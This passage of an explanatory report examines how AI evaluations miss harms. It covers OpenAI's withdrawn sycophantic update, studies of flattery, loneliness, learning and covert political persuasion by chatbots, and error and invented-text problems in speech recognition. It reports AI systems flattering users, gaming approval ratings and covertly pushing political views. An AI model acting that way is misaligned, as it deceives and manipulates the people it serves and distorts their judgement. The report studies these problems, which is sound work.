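The update had good test results, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to see whether it had improved. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial, so good trial results were little reason to trust the training. A bigger trial would have narrowed the margin of error without revealing the problem.

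OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of bad advice could have reached a great many people.

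### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is experts' judgement and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Under the first promise, the testers' doubts might have stopped the April update. But some testers will have doubts about most updates, including many harmless ones. To know how much weight to give such doubts, the company would have to record them and check later how often they were right.

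OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to improve its other automated tests and user trials. An evaluator can test for sycophancy without user votes, for instance by describing the same dispute over a deposit twice, once as the tenant and once as the landlord, and asking each time who is in the right. If the model agrees with both, its answer depends on which side the user is on. This would catch that kind of agreement, but the evaluator would need other tests to catch a model that encourages someone to stop eating.

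OpenAI planned to let some users try new models early and comment on them. This could help if OpenAI asks them detailed questions, but volunteers who enjoy new models may not resemble the people flattery harms most. OpenAI also planned to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, which would let outsiders look for problems sooner.

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it would do less for someone who left a good job on a chatbot's encouragement and is still grateful. OpenAI did not commit in either post to finding out how people fared after taking the model's advice.

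The company also promised to let users choose between several personalities and to seek broader, "democratic" feedback on the model's default behaviour, because one default can't suit everyone. Letting users choose respects differences in taste, but it could make sycophancy worse if people pick the personality that agrees with them most.

### Whether people prefer flattery, and what it does to them

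Experiments since the update suggest that many people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that leading models endorsed users' actions considerably more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

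These experiments are the clearest evidence that users can rate a model more highly when it benefits them less, because both measurements came from the same conversations. A ranking based on those ratings would have put the more harmful model first. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, and some may have apologised later anyway. In some conflicts, the user is in the right, and encouragement to stand firm is good advice.

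Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had people discuss political subjects with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots. Short conversations with these made their views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging ones made their views less so. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased, so asking them to rate fairness as well as quality would still have favoured the agreeable chatbots in this experiment. The comparison doesn't show that a good chatbot should argue with everyone, and a model that laid out the evidence might please people more than a contrarian one while distorting their views less.

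Both experiments concern brief use, and trials that last weeks can show whether such effects grow or fade.

People can also approve of something that doesn't help them without being flattered. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. A user's approval is good evidence of benefit when the user can see the result, as with a birthday poem, but weaker evidence when the result comes later or somewhere else. For example, a patient can like a reassuring answer without knowing that it omits a test they need.

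### The case for approval data

Votes and thumbs-up ratings still have advantages that are hard to get elsewhere. They are cheap, since Arena's visitors are unpaid and ChatGPT users rate answers while using it for something else. They also stay current. A fixed benchmark becomes less reliable as its questions leak into training data, while Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, including about uses that no benchmark designer had thought of. OpenAI admitted it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

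The ratings also come from people who know what they wanted, whereas paid annotators have to guess. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it useful for finding conversations to review.

There is also a moral argument for scoring answers by user approval. Adults are entitled to decide what kind of answer they want, and a company that overrules its users for their own good could easily impose its own taste. This is a good reason to let people choose between a warm tone and a dry one, but it doesn't justify telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant, because a false assessment makes them less able to make their own decision.

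Approval data also worked well in the April update, when feedback from users after the release helped OpenAI see within two days what its tests had missed. Those who complained had noticed the flattery and disliked it, so the public was harder to please than the trial had suggested. The trouble arose because OpenAI used the buttons to train the model to earn approval and then took that approval as proof of quality. A company that wants to keep using them could sensibly judge each release partly on measures that play no part in training, such as the deposit dispute told from both sides.

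## Effects that appear over weeks: loneliness, learning and political opinion

The experiments on flattery were brief. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a month may tire of it, grow attached to it, or stop asking friends for help. Scoring individual answers can't reveal these effects, because they may occur even when every answer is good. Researchers have to follow people over time, and several teams have now done so in randomised trials.

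### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

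Neither the voice nor the subject had a significant effect on these outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy or light use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

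Two smaller trials did include a comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

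In the other trial, 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a model tried to befriend its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents a trait inside a model. Adding the vector to the model's internal activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. At a setting of +1, the model joked and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers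 randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in seeking AI companionship. A company that tested a friendly model for one day would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying it and missed their growing attachment.

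The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so the end of the study may have caused some of it. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendlier model instead of a colder one, one more will show this pattern.

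These trials gave people a chatbot to talk to, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI websites.

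Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). A fall of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the study, the difference between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also had more in-person contact, but mood did not measurably improve and working hours stayed about the same.

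Some participants asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of ChatGPT. This could explain why removing AI had an effect when adding a few minutes of conversation a day did not. An assistant that answers practical questions can replace contact with other people even if nobody treats it as a friend. But only 7.7% of participants' written comments mentioned turning to people instead, while 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. People willing to give up AI for $40 a week may also be unusual, perhaps because they already wanted a break from it.

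In this trial, the benefit of stopping didn't depend on how long people normally spent with AI each day. If heavy use caused loneliness, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most, so this is some reason to doubt that the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial is causal. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, possibly because their habits had had more time to change.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. As with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, this link doesn't by itself show whether using AI lowers wellbeing or people with lower wellbeing use AI more. A randomised trial could show this, but few people would accept an assigned amount of AI use for many months.

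### Learning

Researchers can measure learning with an exam, unlike loneliness, which is hard to measure without asking people how they feel. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) used exams to measure learning among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. *PNAS* published the study in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

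About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions during one autumn term. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints rather than the answer. The instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes, which teachers had supplied.

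The table gives scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, it adds the estimated effect to the average of the classes without one.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped, although neither improved what students could do by themselves. The size of the loss with GPT Base is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points.

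Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base probably lowered exam scores because students used it as a "crutch" and did less of the thinking themselves. Students could also have learned its mistakes, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" and GPT-4 answered it correctly only 51% of the time. But the loss on exam problems was not significantly larger where GPT-4 tended to get the logic of the matching practice problem wrong, and there was only weak evidence of harm from its arithmetic errors. If the main cause was that students did less of the thinking, a better model won't solve the problem. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these exercises, which would raise practice scores but make copying even more tempting.

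Students with GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought that they had done better in the exam. METR's programmers misjudged their own speed in much the same way.

Because the exam came right after the practice, the loss appeared within 90 minutes. The trial doesn't show whether the loss would grow over several years of schooling, or whether students would catch up when they revised.

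Newer experiments have found a similar loss in other tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but after losing it they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Giving up may do more lasting damage than a low score, because people who stop trying get less practice.

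Nobody knows how large such losses are outside experiments. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking, but it doesn't settle how often they do this or how much it harms them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage data show what people get done with AI, but not whether they get better at doing it alone. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, and experimentally varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

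Longer studies won't necessarily find larger effects. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many earlier studies, found no significant difference between short and long interventions, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because long and short studies also differ in their students, subjects and tests. A stronger design would randomly assign students on the same course to use a chatbot for a week or a year and then give them all the same exam.

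### Political opinion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to promote a political view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this would change people's minds. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After the voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

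For 1,422 of them, the chatbot now had hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It was supposed to bring up the policy at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when discussing jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the normal chatbot for the eight weeks. In the final survey, the 632 people in one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

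| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point change has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so covert argument may not have changed any votes. The open conversation clearly changed votes, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9.

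One reason for the difference is that many people never saw the covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not come across the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

To estimate the effect on people the argument did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side:

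0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

So low exposure explains a factor of about two. Among people who heard the argument, the effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a sentence or two in passing is much less convincing than a sustained argument. Hearing it more often didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

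The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people gave their opinion straight after it but might have heard a covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, its estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is only a rough guide because these people were not a random subset. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so the trial doesn't show how much of the 21-point change would have lasted.

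### How long persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world-class debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people, and followed up with people months later. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale.

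AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People who could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than after a conversation unrelated to the charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

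The two research teams found much the same effect for an open conversation, though they seem to disagree about how dangerous AI persuasion is. One team found a shift of 0.49 on a five-point scale, which is 12% of the scale's four-point range. Hackenburg and colleagues found a shift of 12.9 points out of 100 among the people they later surveyed again. Five to ten months after the conversation, only 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

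On the same scale, eight weeks of covert argument moved people by about 1 point. After several months, one open conversation might therefore have changed opinions by about as much as the covert argument did. The comparison is loose because the issues and countries differ, but it suggests that the 21-point change greatly overstates the lasting difference between the two methods.

### Why a realistic study can shrink an effect

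Survey experiments measure how much a conversation changes the people who have it. To estimate the effect on all users, one also has to know how many of them have such a conversation:

effect on all users = share of users reached × effect on those reached

In a paid experiment, everyone assigned to a political conversation has one. If such a conversation changes votes by 21 points but only 1% of users have one, the change among all users is about 0.2 points. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. The share of users who discussed the election at least once was probably higher than this share of conversations.

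A realistic study can shrink benefits for a similar reason, as ChatBench did when people left out facts or ignored correct answers.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. However, their result does not establish an upper limit on the effect a campaign could have, because they told the chatbot to be discreet and changed only its instructions.

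A company could also train its model to be more persuasive, or slant all its political answers. Even a 1-point change could decide a close election.

A company that did this would risk losing users. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, so the harm to the company during the eight weeks would have been small.

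### Why long studies are hard to run

The longer a study lasts, the more people drop out, and this can create a false effect if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In the persuasion trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey. In Zhao's trial, 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others could earn less than $6.

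Dropout could produce an effect as large as the one reported, even if going without AI had no effect. If the quarter of the one-day group who left were 0.29 standard deviations less lonely than their group's average, those who stayed would be 0.10 standard deviations lonelier than that average, which equals the reported effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left. That makes this explanation less likely, but the weighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

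Another weakness is the reliance on participants' own reports. People who give up AI for two weeks know they have done so, and may expect to feel more sociable. Two weeks after Zhao's trial, the two-week group reported using AI significantly less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Exams and donations avoid this problem because they don't rely on self-reports. Kirk's team also offered people extra time to say goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, and 44% took it.

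Models can change during a study too. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a month-long study of ChatGPT at that time would have covered more than one version. Researchers can avoid this by running their own chatbot, as Velez's team did, but the model may be out of date by the time they publish. Zhao's trial depends less on any one version because it compared people with and without whatever assistants they normally used, but nobody can tell which product or feature was responsible for the results.

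Most of these trials also measured only the people who took part. If someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning their sister, the sister misses the conversation too. Researchers could look for effects on other people by randomising whole offices or households and surveying everyone in them, including people who never use AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial of personalised chatbots with 992 people, describes their effects on users' relationships with other people as "largely unexamined".

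### What a company could check before release

A company can test in advance for effects that depend on a visible trait of the answers. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and used GPT-4.1 to score how relationship-seeking each reply was. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a steering setting of about 0.3, and attachment peaked at a setting of about 0.5. A company could use this test to check whether a new model is approaching the level at which people become most attached. But the test is useful only because a month-long trial linked the trait to attachment, and that trial used a single underlying model.

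A company could test whether a tutoring product gives away solutions by asking it "What is the answer?" It would still need to give students an exam to find out whether they learn from the product's hints. It could measure open persuasion in a short experiment before release, but it would need usage data to estimate how many people have such conversations.

Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. A single check before release wouldn't be enough, because a company can change the hidden instructions afterwards.

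The effect in Zhao's trial is the hardest to screen for. A good recipe looks the same whether or not the user would otherwise have asked a relative for it, so testing the answers cannot detect the lost conversation. A company could instead give a new feature to a random half of its users first, then ask both halves a few months later how much time they spend with other people.

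## Speech recognition: what an average error rate hides

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption videos and control their homes, and clinics use it to write up appointments. Developers judge it mainly by one number, the word error rate (WER). They compare the software's transcript with one that a person has checked, and calculate

WER = (S + D + I) / N

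where S is the number of words the software replaced with others (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words the speaker said.

Suppose a doctor says, "Do not take the tablets." If the software drops "not", it makes one deletion in five words, a WER of 20%, and a patient who reads the transcript may take tablets that the doctor warned against. If it writes "these" instead of "the", that substitution also gives a WER of 20%, but the patient will still understand the advice.

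In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores track the harm an error could do. Two clinicians compared faulty automatic transcripts with 298 things that patients had actually said, and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The transcripts had an average WER of about 51%, yet the clinicians most often judged that the errors made no difference. WER and metrics designed to compare meaning were both only weakly related to the clinicians' judgements. In one of the paper's examples, "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding", which is another 20% error.

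The clinicians initially agreed on only 79% of cases (a kappa of 0.54), so harm is harder to score than word errors. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included many poor ones, so their results don't show how common dangerous errors are in practice.

### Who gets the most errors

The same speech recognition product can work worse for some groups of people than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, had error rates of 27% and 15%.

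These averages understate the difference for anyone who needs a usable transcript. The WER was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. If a transcript with that many errors is useless, the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts about 14 times as often, although their average WER was less than twice as high.

The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The researchers therefore attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than the part that predicts the next word, and recommended training on more varied recordings.

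Newer systems make fewer errors. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek et al., 2026) tested 12 of them on role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents. The average WER was 10.1% for speakers of African American English and 7.1% for speakers of General American. The gap seems to have shrunk from 16 points in the 2020 study to 3, but the two studies used different recordings and speakers. Nine of the ten African American speakers in the 2026 test were women, which may have lowered the group's average, since Black women had a much lower WER than Black men in the 2020 study (30% against 41%). The 2026 averages were higher for Scottish (14.1%), Chinese (14.6%) and Singaporean (14.8%) speakers. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so one or two people can noticeably change an average.

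In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether the gap in errors between accents had narrowed over time. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent with the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over the period in only two of them. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a slow decline in the other six.

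They also found that some newer systems were far worse than older ones for particular speakers. In one set, the error rate for people whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The increase was much smaller for standard American speakers. The two systems come from different companies, so few customers would have switched from one to the other, but the comparison shows that a later release date does not guarantee better service.

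Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, but its developers used no English test set designed to represent different accents. Across all the systems, only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported took accents into account. A developer can therefore improve speech recognition for neglected languages without noticing that it has become worse for accents its tests leave out.

Some languages and dialects are also hard to test. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that Chinese dialects remain very difficult to recognise, especially those that differ most from Mandarin in sound and writing. For Min, the benchmark uses Mandarin translations instead of transcripts because the links between Min characters and their pronunciation are so complex. A poor score on Min could therefore come from poor translation as well as poor recognition.

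Speech impairments produce some of the largest differences in error rate. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, in which neurological damage weakens control of the speech muscles. For the two people with mild dysarthria, the leading services had a WER of 1% to 2%. For the four with severe dysarthria, every service had a WER above 51%. An average across all eight speakers would describe neither group. The recordings are public, so some services may have trained on them, which would make even these figures too favourable.

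In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared how six services transcribed the speech of people with and without aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. In transcripts from October 2023, the average word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for people with fluent aphasia, and 21% for those who struggle to produce words.

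### Sentences nobody said

Whisper sometimes adds fluent sentences that aren't in the recording. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed most of this correctly, then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

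The researchers confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. People with aphasia pause more, and transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when silence or background noise made up a larger share of the recording. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found invented text by running Whisper twice and looking for differences, which would miss any sentence it invented both times.

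About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers classed as harmful. This broad category ranges from made-up violence and illnesses to "Thanks for watching!" A stray thank-you is mostly a nuisance, but an invented treatment in someone's medical notes could be dangerous. In one case, a speaker described a viral illness, and Whisper's transcript added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor's visits.

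In their own recordings, Mei and colleagues confirmed that 56 transcripts contained invented text, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. Those speakers supplied about 70% of the recordings, so if invented text had been equally common for all speakers, they would have accounted for about 39 of the 56.

An average WER barely registers any of this. In the bread example, Whisper replaced two of the six words and added nine, a WER of (2 + 9)/6, or 183%. But such cases are rare. If 1.4% of transcripts contain ten invented words each, and recordings average 14 words, the inventions add

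0.014 × 10 / 14 = 0.01

or one percentage point. Mei and colleagues found that decisions about whether to count hesitations and repeated words could change the average WER for speakers with aphasia by up to two points. A buyer who sees 11% instead of 10% can't tell whether the software invents sentences or leaves in a few more "ums".

When a recording contains no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the correct transcript of such a recording is empty, so any text is invented. Evaluators can instead count how often a system produces text for these recordings.

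OpenAI's service has improved since the first tests. *Careless Whisper* retested the 187 problem recordings in December 2023, and only 12 still produced invented text. The same recordings had produced it in 312 of 374 earlier runs, so the drop is too large to be luck. Services from five other companies produced no invented text on these recordings, but the test was easy for them because the recordings had been chosen for Whisper's failures.

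Other companies' newer systems have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings. In one 2025 test, Whisper large-v3, which anyone can download, wrote text for 40% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for the same model on different recordings. The rate depends on the kind of noise researchers choose, and a clinic can't use either figure to predict how often its own notes will contain invented text.

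Aparin and colleagues cut their figure from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity, though this slightly raised WER on speech. A developer who always chose the version with the lowest WER would reject this fix. Another method, *Calm-Whisper* (2025), reduced inventions by more than 80% without making ordinary transcription worse. But such fixes help only if developers adopt them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper is still widely used, and that developers have trained other systems on its transcripts, which can pass the fault on to those systems.

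### How people adapt, and what they want

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States, including Black speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. When software misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves, 27% imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and half stopped using the technology. At the three sites where the survey asked about volume and speed, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Apple's Siri.

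All the participants said they regularly used voice technology, so many of those who "stopped" presumably gave up on a task or a product rather than on the technology altogether. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more effort the participants made than speakers of mainstream English, who sometimes repeat themselves too.

Fifty-four per cent of participants reported feeling excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the software was at fault, and one said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." An earlier study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

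These adaptations can mislead a company that relies on its own usage data. If a customer switches to a "white voice" and the assistant carries out the request, the company records a success. If the customer gives up on the product, the company stops receiving their recordings, and its average WER may improve. The company may also mistake low use for low interest. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on software for people who stutter, cites evidence that they might use speech technology more often if it were more accurate.

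Most of Liang and Wassink's participants still wanted the technology to work. About 81% expected it to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, 76% would give recordings of their voice to improve it, and 63% would pay for a service that handled their dialect better. One participant of Guyanese heritage asked for a Caribbean version of Amazon's Alexa with knowledge of the culture as well as the Creole. People who volunteer for a survey about voice technology are probably more willing to help than others in their communities. Companies could still collect the more varied recordings that researchers recommended in 2020, and the people who provide them could reasonably expect to be paid.

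Users may also disagree with researchers about what a correct transcript is. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a halting sentence. All six preferred the tidiest, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", without the stutters and repetitions. In discussions, people with aphasia also saw a use for fuller transcripts in speech therapy, as a record of their progress. The choice affects WER, which is measured against the transcript that researchers treat as correct. Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service when the researchers kept most of the hesitations in that transcript, but a higher one when they removed them.

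### Whether better accuracy closes the gaps

Whether these gaps will close as systems become more accurate overall, as is often predicted, depends partly on how one measures them. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, and the relative gap is their ratio. If one group's WER falls from 20% to 10% while another's falls from 10% to 5%, the absolute gap halves, but the first group's error rate is still twice the second's.

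Among the systems that Beck and colleagues tested, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was much more accurate overall than Whisper large-v3. The table gives WER in per cent, with the gap and ratio relative to General American.

| Accent | WER, Whisper | WER, Qwen | Gap in points, Whisper → Qwen | Ratio, Whisper → Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General American | 9.9 | 5.0 | | |
| African American | 15.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 → 2.2 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
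| Singaporean | 18.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 → 5.9 | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Indian | 11.9 | 10.3 | 2.0 → 5.3 | 1.2 → 2.1 |

Qwen makes fewer errors for every group. For African American speakers, both the gap and the ratio are smaller. For Singaporean speakers, the gap is smaller but the ratio is larger, and for Indian speakers both are larger. The samples are small but enough to show that better average accuracy can help some groups more than others.

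Someone who dictates a letter cares mainly about their own error rate. In a letter of 1,000 words, an Indian speaker would have about 103 errors to correct with Qwen instead of 119 with Whisper. That is an improvement for them, even though an American's errors would fall further, from 99 to 50. Differences between speakers matter more when they compete, as job applicants do. Some employers use software to score transcripts of video interviews, and switching from Whisper to Qwen would take an Indian applicant's transcript from about 20% more errors than an American's to about twice as many.

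Neither measure shows how much harm the remaining errors could cause. Suppose an older system makes 100 errors in transcribing a medical consultation, and two of them are dangerous because they reverse the meaning of a sentence. A newer system makes 50 errors in the same consultation, which halves the WER, but four of them are dangerous in this way. A doctor might also check the newer system's transcript less carefully, because most of it looks right.

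The reply is weakest for people for whom current systems barely work. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier research in which adapting a system to individual speakers with dysarthria reduced their errors by about 37%. That would lower a WER of 60% to about 38%, which is a large gain, but more than a third of the words would still be wrong, and the speaker has to record training material first.

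## How to choose an evaluation method and check it

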